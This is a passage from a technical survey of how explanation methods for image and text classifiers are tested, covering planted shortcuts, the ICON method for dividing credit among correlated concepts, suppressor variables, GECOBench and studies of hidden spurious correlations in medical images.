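Even the strongest of these checks shows only that the network uses the planted concept. If the network also uses other features, an explanation that lists them is correct. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) similarly objects that tests of shortcut-removal methods confirm that a model avoids certain known shortcuts, but not that it uses relevant features instead.

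Unplanned shortcuts can appear even in carefully designed experiments. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label. The networks relied most on ethnicity, but none of the three concepts fully explained their near-perfect accuracy on images like those in the training set. The researchers suspect that the networks also used a shortcut nobody had labelled.

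Some shortcuts would be hard for a person to recognise. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) describes filtering photographs to keep only certain spatial frequencies, which are patterns of fine or coarse detail. If a network still recognises at least 60% of a class's images after filtering, the remaining frequencies count as a strong shortcut for that class. A standard ResNet-50 had such shortcuts for classes including airliners, zebras and container ships. An annotator couldn't draw a box around a frequency, so SECA would at best list something that contains it.

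This makes it difficult to measure an explanation's precision, the share of its listed concepts that the network really uses. Suppose an explanation lists ten concepts, of which two are planted and confirmed. Its precision could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, depending on how many of the other eight the network uses. Balayn and colleagues' experiment, for example, can't show whether concepts like "coat" in D3 occasionally influenced the network or were noise from the saliency maps.

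An unexpected concept in an explanation can be a real shortcut that the model learned. In the ImageNet training set, many photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often with the name of a carton factory. Nobody had planted the watermark, but saliency maps for a ResNet-50 highlighted it. To find out whether the network used it, Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to all the images in ImageNet's validation set. Accuracy over all 1,000 classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. If the watermark had only covered up the objects, accuracy on cartons should have fallen too. Instead it rose by 40 percentage points, which showed that the network was using the watermark to recognize cartons.

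Similar tests could settle many of the other cases. An explanation usually lists few enough concepts that an experimenter can change each unexpected one in a hundred photographs and measure how the scores change. She could recolour the shirts that SECA listed in D2, for example, or replace them with jackets. If the scores hardly changed, "shirt" would very probably be a false positive.

Random labels can remove most of the doubt in advance. When r is 0.5, nothing outside the planted concept predicts the label, so a network with near-perfect accuracy is unlikely to use anything else. An explanation that names "shirt" would then almost certainly be wrong. Some doubt remains because useless features could still shift the scores slightly without changing the output. Random labels also sacrifice realism, because a network trained on them learns nothing about how men and women, or ambulances and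 vans, differ.

A less drastic option is to plant a decoy, a concept that resembles the planted one but is unrelated to the label. In their beer reviews, Zhou and colleagues linked the articles in one half of each review to the label and chose those in the other half at random. All the networks were over 97% accurate, so they can't have been relying much on the random articles. Yet when the useful articles were in the second half, the random ones received about as much attention weight (12.6%, compared with 12.0% for the useful ones, averaged over 11 runs).

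They also tested rationale models, which select some of a review's words and classify the review from those words alone. One version often selected random articles and missed useful ones. The random articles are clear false positives because the experimenters made them useless. A decoy sticker could reveal the same fault in explanations of the ambulance classifier, but it wouldn't show whether the classifier uses the sky.

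## How credit is divided among correlated concepts

Suppose an ambulance classifier outputs 1 if a photograph shows a cross sign and 0 if it doesn't. An auditor tests it on the 100 photographs from the ConExp example, of which 40 show a cross and a blue sky, 10 only a cross, 10 only a blue sky and 40 neither. The cross and the blue sky have a correlation of 0.6, so the sky predicts the output fairly well, even though changing its colour would not affect the output.

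Many measures of importance use R², the share of the variation in the output that a linear regression explains. On its own, the cross explains all of it and the sky explains 36% (0.6 squared). These figures add up to 136% because the two regressions both count the variation that the concepts share. Statisticians have several ways of dividing it:

| Method | Cross | Blue sky |
|---|---|---|
| Each concept alone (marginal R²) | 1.00 | 0.36 |
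| What each adds to the other (partial R²) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley R²) | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Cross first, then what the sky adds | 1.00 | 0 |
| Sky first, then what the cross adds | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The correct credit is 1 for the cross and 0 for the sky. Partial R² gives the sky 0 but leaves 0.36 unassigned. Taking the cross first gives the correct credit, but the auditor needs a reason to choose that order.

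In this example she could find one, because 20 of the photographs show only one of the two concepts, and the output always matches whether the cross is present. Real audits are harder because they often involve dozens of concepts and only a few hundred images.

### ICON

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) argues that linear probes and CAVs produce false positives because they test one concept at a time. Its method, ICON (Independent Canonical Concepts), analyses all the concepts together. It calculates what share of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the others, and what share none of them explains.

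ICON needs two tables with one row per image in the audit set. Table H contains the layer's activations. Table C contains the concept labels and the correct class, which Rane and colleagues call the outcome. The method puts every column on the same scale, then takes two steps.

**Partial least squares.** ICON looks for a weighted sum of the concepts and a weighted sum of the activations that vary together as much as possible. It chooses weights u and v, each of length 1, to maximise

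Cov(Hu, Cv).

The method then subtracts what this pair explains from both tables and repeats the search on the remainder, stopping when a new pair would add less than 1% of the total squared covariance. The resulting activation patterns are uncorrelated, so their variances can be added without double counting.

**Sequential allocation.** Each pattern still depends on several concepts, which may be correlated. ICON ranks the concepts by their squared weights in v and adds them to a regression in that order. Each concept gets credit only for the variation that the concepts before it didn't explain. Its importance for the layer is the sum over all the patterns:

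importance of concept k = Σᵢ ‖γᵢ‖² ΔSSᵢₖ / Var(H),

where ΔSSᵢₖ is the variance that concept k adds for pattern i, and γᵢ records how strongly the pattern appears in each activation. The importances and the unexplained share add up to 1.

If we leave the outcome out of the opening example, the weights are proportional to each concept's correlation with the output, which is 1 for the cross and 0.6 for the sky. The cross therefore goes first and gets all the credit.

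### The strongest concept takes what it shares

Rane and colleagues acknowledge that giving shared variation to the strongest concept is a convention. They chose it because it reduces false positives when an auditor screens a long list of concepts. The main alternative, the Shapley value used in ConceptSHAP, divides shared variation evenly. In the opening example, equal sharing gives the sky 18% of the credit even though the sky contributes nothing.

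The convention works less well when the network uses both concepts. Suppose the classifier adds 0.6 for a cross and 0.4 for a blue sky, for the same photographs. The table shows each concept's share of the total credit.

| Method | Cross | Blue sky |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from changing each concept separately | 69% | 31% |
| Partial R² | 69% | 31% |
| Shapley R² | 58% | 42% |
| Strongest first | 87% | 13% |

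The top row is the natural reference because it measures how much the output varies when someone switches a single concept on and off. ICON's convention gives the sky less than half the share it has in that row, and equal sharing comes closer. However, using variance for the reference is also a choice. The causal concept effect, which doesn't square the differences as variance does, would give 60% and 40%, close to the Shapley values.

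Partial R² matches the top row exactly because, with only two concepts, the overlap reduces both scores by the same factor. With more concepts, those with close correlates lose more credit, and an important concept can end up with almost none.

The convention can also give most of the credit to something the network doesn't use. The "strongest" concept is the one most closely correlated with the activations, which isn't always the one the network uses most. For example, a network might add one point each for a cross, a light and a stripe, where each appears independently in half the photographs and a vehicle is an ambulance if it has at least two of them. Each concept explains a third of the variation in the total, but the correct class explains 75%. At the output, ICON would therefore credit the class first and leave 25% for the three concepts the network actually uses. It would also divide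 that 25% unevenly (about 3, 6 and 17 percentage points), even though the network gives the three concepts equal weight.

ICON would assign a large share of the credit to "outcome", which Rane and colleagues interpret as a stand-in for useful features missing from the list. No useful features are missing in this case, so a large share for the outcome doesn't rule out that the network relies on several listed shortcuts that together predict the class.

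These disagreements disappear if the concepts in the audit set are uncorrelated. The auditor could keep ten photographs of each of the four kinds. The cross and the sky would then be uncorrelated, and every method would give 100% and 0% for the first classifier and 69% and 31% for the second. However, she would have to discard 60 photographs, and balancing the set becomes harder with every concept she adds.

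### One hundred concepts, of which 85 do nothing

To test ICON against a known answer, Rane and colleagues used ToyBrains, their own generator of small images made of coloured shapes. Sixteen attributes set the position, colour and intensity of the shapes. One attribute carries the true signal, which is related to the class. The other 15 each depend on one concept from a pool of 100:

| What the concept does | Number |
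|---|---|
| Affects both the image and the class (confounder) | 2 |
| Affects only the image | 13 |
| Affects only the class | 3 |
| Correlates with one of the 15 image concepts (r = 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6) | 60 |
| Nothing | 22 |

The last three groups contain 85 concepts. None of them affects the image, so none can affect a network that sees only the image, and their true importance is exactly zero. For the others, the researchers kept the trained network fixed and calculated

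importance of z = Var(E[H | do(z)]) / Var(H),

the share of the layer's variance that comes from setting z to each of its values. This uses interventions, like the causal concept effect, but it applies to a whole layer rather than the output.

The experiment used 90 networks, one trained for each combination of six mixtures of true signal and confounders, five layer sizes and three random starts. Each audit used 500 images and 30 concepts drawn from the pool. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated importances, after each set is rescaled to add up to 1. An error of 0.22 means that 22% of the credit went to the wrong concepts.

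| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

The other methods included Shapley R², linear probes and two kinds of CAV. For all seven, most of the error in the two hidden layers came from the confounders and the concepts that merely correlated with something real. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.6 multiplied the credit a linear probe gave a useless concept by 8 to 12, compared with at most 1.2 for ICON.

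Partial R² also resisted this effect, but it gave more credit than ICON did to useless concepts, even uncorrelated ones. This is probably because of noise, since a regression on 30 concepts and 500 images always finds some chance associations. With about 5,000 images, partial R² matched ICON's error in the layer before the output, whereas ICON's error levelled off at about 250 images. Much of ICON's advantage over partial R² therefore seems to be that it needs less data. That is valuable in medicine, where researchers may have labels for only a few hundred patients.

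The comparison is less fair to probes and CAVs. Rane and colleagues note that probe and CAV scores are not shares of variance, so part of their error comes from the difference in scale.

The simulation also suits ICON's convention of giving shared variation to the strongest concept. The 15 concepts that affect the images are independent, so a listed concept may share variation with a useless correlate, but never with another listed concept that the network also uses. The outcome is a partial exception, because it correlates with both confounders and stands in for the true signal. The convention is still nearly always right in this simulation. A simulation in which the two confounders were correlated would show how much accuracy ICON loses when the convention is wrong.

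### A microscope the network has never seen

The next tests used photographs of skin from ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 images in nine diagnostic classes. Rane and colleagues removed the 795 images with a visible microscope lens, then added an artificial lens to some of the melanomas. They trained ten networks, with the lens in 0% to 90% of the melanoma images in steps of 10 percentage points. To measure each network's reliance on the lens, they compared its accuracy on similar images with its accuracy on images without the lens. The difference grew from 0.2 percentage points when 10% of melanomas had the lens to 7.0 points when 90% did.

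ICON's estimate also grew. ICON audited all ten networks on the same images. It assigned the lens almost none of the credit at the output of the clean network and 43% at the output of the most biased one. These are shares of the credit assigned to the listed concepts and classes. At the output, ICON left about 55% of the variation unexplained for the clean network and 42% for the network trained with 40% of melanomas marked. In the hidden layers, it left 80% or more unexplained.

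Comparing layers showed that the clean network had filtered out the lens by the fifth layer from the end, while the biased network kept it up to the output. Both represented the lens in their early layers because it was visible in the audit images, so a probe there would have found it equally easily in either network.

In another test, the clean network stayed fixed while the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94 across nine audit sets. No training image contained the lens, so the lens should have had zero importance on every set. ICON gave it less than 1% of the credit in the last two layers. The linear probe's score for the lens rose with the correlation and reached 12%, and both kinds of CAV also gave it substantial credit.

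BAM compares two networks on the same images, whereas this control tests one network on nine sets of images. A method that describes only the images gives that network nine different scores. An experimenter who has planted a bias can run this check with little extra work, since it needs only a network trained without the bias and a few altered audit sets.

Rane and colleagues then did the same with two correlated artefacts. They added a timestamp to some of the images that contained a lens, and audited a network that had learned to use the lens but had never seen a timestamp. Across the audit sets, the correlation between the two artefacts rose from 0.32 to 0.95. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%, while the probe's score for it rose with the correlation. Ordinary CAVs gave it between 0.5% and 11%, depending on the audit set.

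Both controls assume that features absent from a network's training data do not affect its output. This is plausible but not certain, because the lens could cover part of a mole or resemble something the network uses. Adding the lens to a few hundred images and measuring the change in the clean network's scores would have tested the assumption directly.

### Brain scans and the follow-up checks

Rane and colleagues also applied ICON without a known ground truth, using brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They supplied 30 concepts covering demographics, health, income, test results and scanner settings.

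One network identified binge drinkers from their scans with 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. At its output, ICON gave the most credit to sex and almost no additional credit to the outcome. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, along with the outcome and several health-related concepts. To check ICON's result, the researchers trained another network on participants chosen so that sex no longer correlated with binge drinking. Its accuracy was 53.3%, so about two thirds of the advantage over guessing had gone. This is good support for ICON's result, although it comes from a different network and the remaining 3.3 points could come from a weak signal of some other kind.

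The other network estimated people's ages and was off by 2.89 years on average. ICON attributed 77% of the variation in its output to age and less than 1% to everything else, leaving 22% unexplained. The linear probe ranked employment status highest after age, because an estimate of someone's age allows a reasonable guess about whether they have retired.

The researchers tested the five concepts each method ranked highest after age, eight in all. For each concept, they first compared the network's error on two groups with the same ages, one in which the concept correlated with age as usual and one in which it didn't. If the network used the concept as a substitute for age, its error should be larger in the second group. They then used a conditional independence test to check whether the concept provides any information about the network's estimate that age and the other seven concepts don't.

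| Concept | ICON (rank) | Probe (rank) | Change in error (years) | P-value of independence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of scan | 0.004 (1) | 0.001 | not feasible | < 0.001 |
| Reaction time | 0.001 (2) | 0.082 (3) | +0.010 | < 0.001 |
| Frequency of alcohol use | 0.001 (3) | 0.007 | −0.031 | < 0.001 |
| Scanner table position | 0.001 (4) | 0.000 | −0.069 | 0.48 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.001 (5) | 0.072 (5) | +0.038 | 0.0065 |
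| Household income | 0.000 | 0.072 (4) | +0.024 | 0.011 |
| Sex | 0.000 | 0.108 (2) | −0.002 | 0.44 |
| Employment status | 0.000 | 0.360 (1) | not feasible | 0.15 |

None of the changes in error was significant. The independence test found exactly ICON's top three concepts and none of the three that only the probe had ranked highly.

The agreement is a little less impressive than it looks. Blood pressure very narrowly missed the corrected threshold of 0.00625, and ICON's second to fifth concepts have the same score to three decimal places. The independence test also measures nearly the same thing as ICON does once ICON has put age first. The comparison of errors is more independent, but the researchers couldn't run it for either method's top concept. With employment status, for example, the problem was that the youngest age groups contained no retired people.

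The 77% for age mostly restates how accurate the network is. The network's estimates had an R² of 0.75, so age was bound to explain at least 75% of their variation if ICON put it first. The figure doesn't show whether the network estimates age from healthy ageing of the brain or from a mixture of other cues that correlate with age. The comparison of errors is better evidence against the network's use of the cues it covered.

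### Audit sets that give different answers

In the clean-model control, the researchers changed the audit set deliberately. Auditors usually have to use whatever labelled data they can find, and the choice of dataset can change an explanation just as much. The hockey-arena explanations of Ramaswamy and colleagues were one example. They also found that the same classifier's top concepts for "corn field" included field, plant and sky with the ADE20k dataset, but tyre, sky and dog with Pascal. When they named individual neurons by the concept that activated them most, 60 of 123 neurons got very different names from the two datasets. One was named a pool-table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal.

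Ramaswamy and colleagues also found a reason to doubt many of the listed concepts. When they trained linear models on a network's activations to detect concepts, many concepts were harder to recognise than the classes they were supposed to explain. On a scale where a perfect detector scores 100, the median was 7.6 for concepts and 37.5 for scenes. All five concepts in the explanation of "bathroom" scored lower than "bathroom" itself. An explanation such as "bathroom, because of the toilet and the shower" suggests that the network detects those objects and infers the room from them. If a network can barely detect a screen door, though, the door probably appears in the explanation because bathrooms often have one. This isn't conclusive, since the activations came from a network trained on other images, but the researchers found no significant difference when they used one trained on scenes.

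One recommendation is to choose an audit set that resembles the training data. This avoids testing a network on unfamiliar pictures, but it also preserves the correlations between concepts that make credit hard to divide. An auditor would do better with photographs like those in the training data but with the concepts in different combinations.

### Accurate probes for the wrong feature

Correlation can also cause errors before credit is divided, because a probe trained for one concept may respond to a correlated one instead. An auditor who trains a probe for "car" assumes that it responds to cars, especially if it is accurate. *Probing the Probes* tests this assumption with probes that are never shown the concept they are supposed to detect.

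The experimenter first trains an ordinary probe on 50 images with cars and 50 without, then runs it on more images without cars and collects 50 that it wrongly labels "car", perhaps because they show roads. A second probe learns to separate these mislabeled images from other images without cars. None of its training images contains a car, so it can learn only what tends to accompany cars.

Over 148 concepts, the second kind of probe was right 74% of the time on new images, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. The vectors for the two kinds also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for the related concepts "sink" and "toilet". Much of an ordinary "car" probe's accuracy therefore seems to come from roads and other surroundings.

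Another test replaced the background of each image with a random one. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Pasted backgrounds may lower accuracy for other reasons, but a drop this large suggests that the probes had learned little about the objects themselves. Training a probe to match the object's outline, regardless of its position in the image, raised accuracy on random backgrounds to 61% but lowered accuracy on the original images to 73%. An auditor who chose between the probes by their accuracy on the original images would therefore have chosen the one that did worse on random backgrounds.

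A biased probe may reflect a poor choice of example images or a real confusion inside the network. In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) separate the two causes by retraining the probe on examples with random backgrounds. If the bias disappears, it came from the examples, and if it remains, it may come from the network. They tested more than 50 concepts in seven networks and found that background biases, such as poor performance on road scenes, were common. Random backgrounds removed at least part of the bias.

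ICON can't correct for surroundings that nobody has labelled. If the auditor in the opening example had labelled the sky but not the cross, the sky would get 36% of the credit and ICON would report the other 64% as unexplained. The large unexplained share is a useful warning, which probes and CAVs don't give. But Rane and colleagues point out that it can also mean the network represents a listed concept in a way a linear method can't capture. The unexplained share also never shows which concept is missing.

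### Concepts that help without predicting the label

So far the disputed concepts have been related to the label but unused by the network. A network can also use a suppressor, which is a feature that has no relationship with the label but still improves the model's predictions. Stefan Haufe and his colleagues have argued for more than a decade that suppressors undermine the usual interpretation of explanations.

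*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses an example with two features:

x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η.

Here z determines the label and η is an unrelated disturbance. For example, ambulances might have white paint (z = 1) and vans dark paint (z = −1), while the weather makes everything in a photograph brighter (η = 1) or duller (η = −1). The classifier measures the brightness of the vehicle, x₁, and of the sky, x₂.

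| Vehicle | Weather | Vehicle brightness x₁ | Sky brightness x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | bright | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ambulance | dull | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Van | bright | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Van | dull | −2 | −1 | −1 |

If all four cases are equally common, the sky alone doesn't help predict the class. The brightness of the vehicle alone gives 75% accuracy, because a value of 0 could mean either class. Subtracting the sky's value from the vehicle's gives 100% accuracy, so a well-trained model will use the sky, even though the weather is the same for ambulances and vans.

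Haufe and his colleagues regard credit for the sky as an error. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one statistically related to the label. It tested popular explanation methods on generated data with suppressors, and many performed poorly by this standard. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), this means experts can't straightforwardly use such explanations to judge whether a model is sound. A doctor who saw that a cancer detector gave weight to a feature unrelated to cancer might reject a good model or look for a biological link that doesn't exist.

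The sky belongs in the explanation under the definition of ground truth used here, though, because darkening it without altering the vehicle would change the classifier's output. The doctor's mistake is to conclude that a feature is a sign of cancer because the model uses it.

Still, people will make that mistake if an explanation only lists concepts and their importances. Saying how the concepts combine would help a great deal. For example, "the vehicle is bright compared with the sky" describes the classifier correctly and wouldn't lead anyone to think that ambulances are more common in good weather.

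The methods also differ in how much credit they give the suppressor, the sky. Marginal R² gives it none and Shapley R² gives it a quarter. ICON would give it half if the outcome weren't on the list. Rane and colleagues recommend listing the outcome, and ICON would then give the outcome all the credit and the sky none, because the classifier's output matches the label perfectly. That setting would therefore satisfy Haufe's criterion but hide the model's use of the sky from the auditor.

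### GECOBench

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze, Haufe and colleagues (2024) apply the same standard to language models. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of well-known books and wrote female, male and non-binary versions of each. For example, they changed "she" to "he" or "they" and otherwise adjusted only the grammar. In one dataset they changed every gendered word, and in the other only those that refer to the subject of the sentence. A model has to identify the version. Because every sentence appears in all three versions, only the changed words are related to the label.

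An explanation method gives each word in a sentence a share of the credit, and its score is the sum of the shares it gives to the changed words. If a sentence has two changed words and the method gives 0.9 to one and 0 to the other, it scores 0.9. Wilming and colleagues chose this measure, which penalises false positives but not omissions, because a model might need only one of the changed words.

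Wilming and colleagues tested eight methods on versions of BERT that differed in how much of the model they had retrained. Integrated gradients always did better than assigning credit at random. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of a sentence, and Gradient SHAP were also among the best. When only the words for the subject had changed, most scores were below 0.25. Scores improved when the researchers retrained or adjusted BERT's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, and were higher still for a small model trained only on these sentences. The researchers suggest that BERT had learned gender stereotypes from its original training texts and that the explanations partly reflected those stereotypes.

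None of the eight methods beat a baseline that doesn't use the model. The baseline calculates the covariance between each word and the label, so it gives the same credits whatever model the researchers are explaining. Its success shows that GECOBench measures whether an explanation is true to the data. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge this and don't expect every method to do well by this standard. For an auditor, GECOBench has the same weakness as Balayn and colleagues' tests with stamped photographs, because a method can get a top score without using the model.

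A low score is therefore ambiguous. In "She touches the heart of her Aunt", "Aunt" stays the same in all three versions if only the subject changes. A model might still need it to work out which words describe the subject, in which case "Aunt" would be a suppressor and GECOBench would count any credit for it as an error. In another sentence, one method gave a lot of credit to the name "Bella" when explaining a version of BERT that was nearly always right. The method may have made a mistake, or BERT may have associated the name with women. Replacing "Bella" with other names and recording how BERT's scores changed would help to distinguish between these two possibilities.

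## Do results on planted biases carry over to real ones?

Planted biases, such as a sticker, a date stamp or a microscope lens, are easy to see and closely tied to a class, and the experimenter knows what a good explanation should contain. Shortcuts in real data can be very different. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand et al., 2025) describes artefacts that occur naturally in medical images. Some are objects, such as rulers and band-aids in photographs of skin, but others are slight shifts in colour or brightness between scanners, which a saliency map can't highlight in any one place. A real network may also rely a little on each of many shortcuts, and the auditor has no list of them. A method that finds a yellow sticker on 95% of the ambulances might still miss that the ambulance photographs came from a slightly different camera.

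Researchers who use planted biases can reply that their tests set a minimum requirement. A method that misses the planted sticker will probably miss the real camera bias, so the test can rule out bad methods even if it can't show that the others will work on real data. This is reasonable as long as planted biases are easier to find than real ones. Several groups have explored this by making planted biases less visible, hiding them from the tester, or planting more than one.

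### When the tester doesn't know what to look for

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag printed on the images. They test whether explanations would reveal that reliance.

They used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand, grading arthritis from an X-ray of the knee, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task they planted one of three signals in a single class. The signals were a tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blur of the background that is hard to see. To confirm that a network relied on a signal, they calculated a spurious score,

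score = P( f(x with signal) = j | f(x) ≠ j ),

where x is an image without the signal and j is the class that has the signal in training. Suppose a network assigns 100 X-rays to other classes, and adding the tag makes it assign 90 of them to "pre-puberty". Its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues call a network biased if it scores above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scores below 0.1 for all three signals in every class. The score covers only the three planted signals, and they acknowledge that a normal network could still use some other shortcut.

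Three measures then compare the explanations of biased and normal networks:

- Known signal detection: how closely the biased network's explanation, for an image with the signal, matches an ideal one that gives the signal all the credit. Higher is better.
- Cause for concern: how similar the two networks' explanations are for images without the signal. If they are very similar, an auditor who has only such images has no reason to be suspicious. Lower is better.
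- False alarm: how similar the two networks' explanations are for images with the signal. If they are very similar, a normal network can look biased. Lower is better.

For saliency maps, the comparison uses a standard index of visual similarity. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for hand X-rays. The results for the blur come from a longer version of the paper.

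| Signal and measure | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur: known signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
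| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Visibility made a large difference. The maps resembled the ideal explanation fairly well for the tag but hardly at all for the blur, even though the tester knew where the blur was. Someone who had tested these methods only with tags would have trusted them far too much.

The maps also gave false positives. When Adebayo and colleagues showed tagged images to normal networks, the maps still resembled the ideal explanation for a network that relies on the tag. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched that ideal slightly better for the normal networks (0.76) than for the biased ones (0.71). The similarity index may partly explain this, because an ideal map is mostly blank and would score as somewhat similar to any other mostly blank map.

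The evidence on unknown signals is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal a signal when the auditor has only images without it. But apart from guided backpropagation, the methods had cause-for-concern scores below 0.4 on hand X-rays, which counts as weak similarity under the paper's own guide, so the maps of the two networks did differ. An auditor can't tell whether a score of 0.37 is alarming without a baseline from pairs of normal networks, whose maps would also differ somewhat because training starts from random weights.

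For TCAV, they used concepts such as the bones that a radiologist inspects to judge a child's age. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they tested for them, but struggled with the blur. It also gave fewer false alarms than the maps. When they tested only the legitimate concepts, the scores for biased and normal networks did not differ significantly. TCAV scores only the concepts it is given, so an untested tag could only have shown up indirectly, for example as unusually low scores for the bones, and this result suggests that an auditor can't count on that.

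The third kind of explanation ranks the training images by their estimated influence on the network's error for a given test image. For an X-ray with a tag, a biased network's most influential images include more tagged ones. However, the auditor has to choose a tagged X-ray and then notice what the influential images have in common. A common quality measure, the share of influential images that belong to the same class as the test image, improved when the network was biased, so it could make a bad network look better.

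ACE discovers concepts by itself, but this doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Adebayo and colleagues tested its segmentation step in the longer version of the paper, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

Finally, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the 200 had trained a machine-learning model before, and some of the 200 had been warned about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

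| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Biased network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Biased network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV scores rejected the biased network. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV each lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, so some participants may have noticed something wrong. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an engineer who gave that rating might well approve the network for use in the hospital.

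### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that these measures are very hard to interpret. They tested the measures on artificial heatmaps, some perfect and some pure noise. For known signal detection, the perfect heatmaps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. The other two measures also hardly separated them.

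Their alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier. For each of three planted signals (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks that relied on the signal and 100 that didn't. They then trained the classifier on explanations of 70 networks of each kind to predict whether a network relied on the signal. The score is the classifier's accuracy on the remaining 60 networks, where 0.5 is chance.

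On generated pictures of three-dimensional shapes, integrated gradients scored between 0.99 and 1.00, and a method that extracts concepts scored between 0.57 and 0.72. The classifier recognised biased networks from their heatmaps almost perfectly, even when the picture had no planted signal and belonged to an unaffected class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that would have alerted a person. They conclude that explanations often contain a lot of information about unknown shortcuts, but that people fail to notice it.

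This fairly corrects the claim that the explanations are uninformative, but it doesn't help the engineer much. The classifier had learned from 140 networks with known labels, half of them biased by the same signal it later had to detect. An auditor with one ambulance classifier has no such collection, and she could build one only if she already knew the shortcut. A more relevant test would be to train the classifier on networks biased by squares and stripes, then give it one biased by noise.

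### Failures defined by several attributes

A network can also have a blind spot, a group of images with something in common on which it makes unusually many mistakes. For example, an ambulance classifier might do well on night scenes and on snow scenes but fail when it is both night and snowy. Finding this blind spot is a multi-concept problem because neither "night" nor "snow" describes it alone.

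*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb et al., 2022) introduced SpotCheck, a benchmark for methods that find blind spots. According to *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), which reuses the benchmark, the network classifies generated images by whether they contain a square. The experimenter makes the network misclassify images with chosen attributes, such as a particular background, object colour or accompanying object. The experimenter therefore knows every planted blind spot and can count how many a method finds and how many of its findings are false.

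Plumb and colleagues found that a method's success depends on its settings, the number of blind spots, how specific each one is, and which attributes define it. Networks with a single blind spot were easier, so they warn that testing only on these may misrepresent how methods perform on real networks, which can have several. The same warning applies to many of the tests with stickers and captions.

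Specific blind spots are probably harder to find partly because they contain fewer images. If each attribute is independently present in half the images, two occur together in a quarter of them and five in about 3%. An audit set of 300 images would contain only about nine from the five-attribute blind spot.

Plumb and colleagues also ran experiments with MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and report that the trends from SpotCheck held there too. This is encouraging evidence that findings from synthetic data can carry over to real data. But these trends concern what makes blind spots harder to find, so a method that finds 80% of them in SpotCheck may not find 80% in photographs.

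### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Explanation methods have found some natural shortcuts, such as the watermark on ImageNet's carton images, and ICON's brain-scan checks are a related success. Pahde and colleagues report more systematic results from four medical datasets of skin photographs, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings. They found both planted and naturally occurring biases and reduced the networks' reliance on them.

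Their procedure begins by flagging images with unusual explanations, or unusual concepts inside the network, for people to inspect. Once people have confirmed an artefact, a CAV h learned from the examples gives every other image a bias score,

s = h · a(x),

where a(x) is the image's activations. People check the images with the highest scores, correct the labels and fit the CAV again. The procedure doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular artefact at the start, but someone has to recognise it when it appears.

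Natural shortcuts make a realistic test, but researchers can't use them to measure how many shortcuts a method misses, because nobody knows how many a network has learned. Testing on known shortcuts doesn't solve this. Earlier methods or attentive people have already found those, so they are likely to be easier to spot than the rest, and a test on them may be too easy even though they are real.

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, published an independent comparison of ways to correct networks that rely on shortcuts. It covers synthetic and real images, with little data and very strong correlations. The researchers built two biased versions of every dataset, so the strength of the correlations is artificial even where the images are real. They compared three methods based on explanations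 with two that aren't:

| Method | Based on explanations | How it corrects the network |
|---|---|---|
| CFKD | yes | adds edited images in which the shortcut and the class no longer match |
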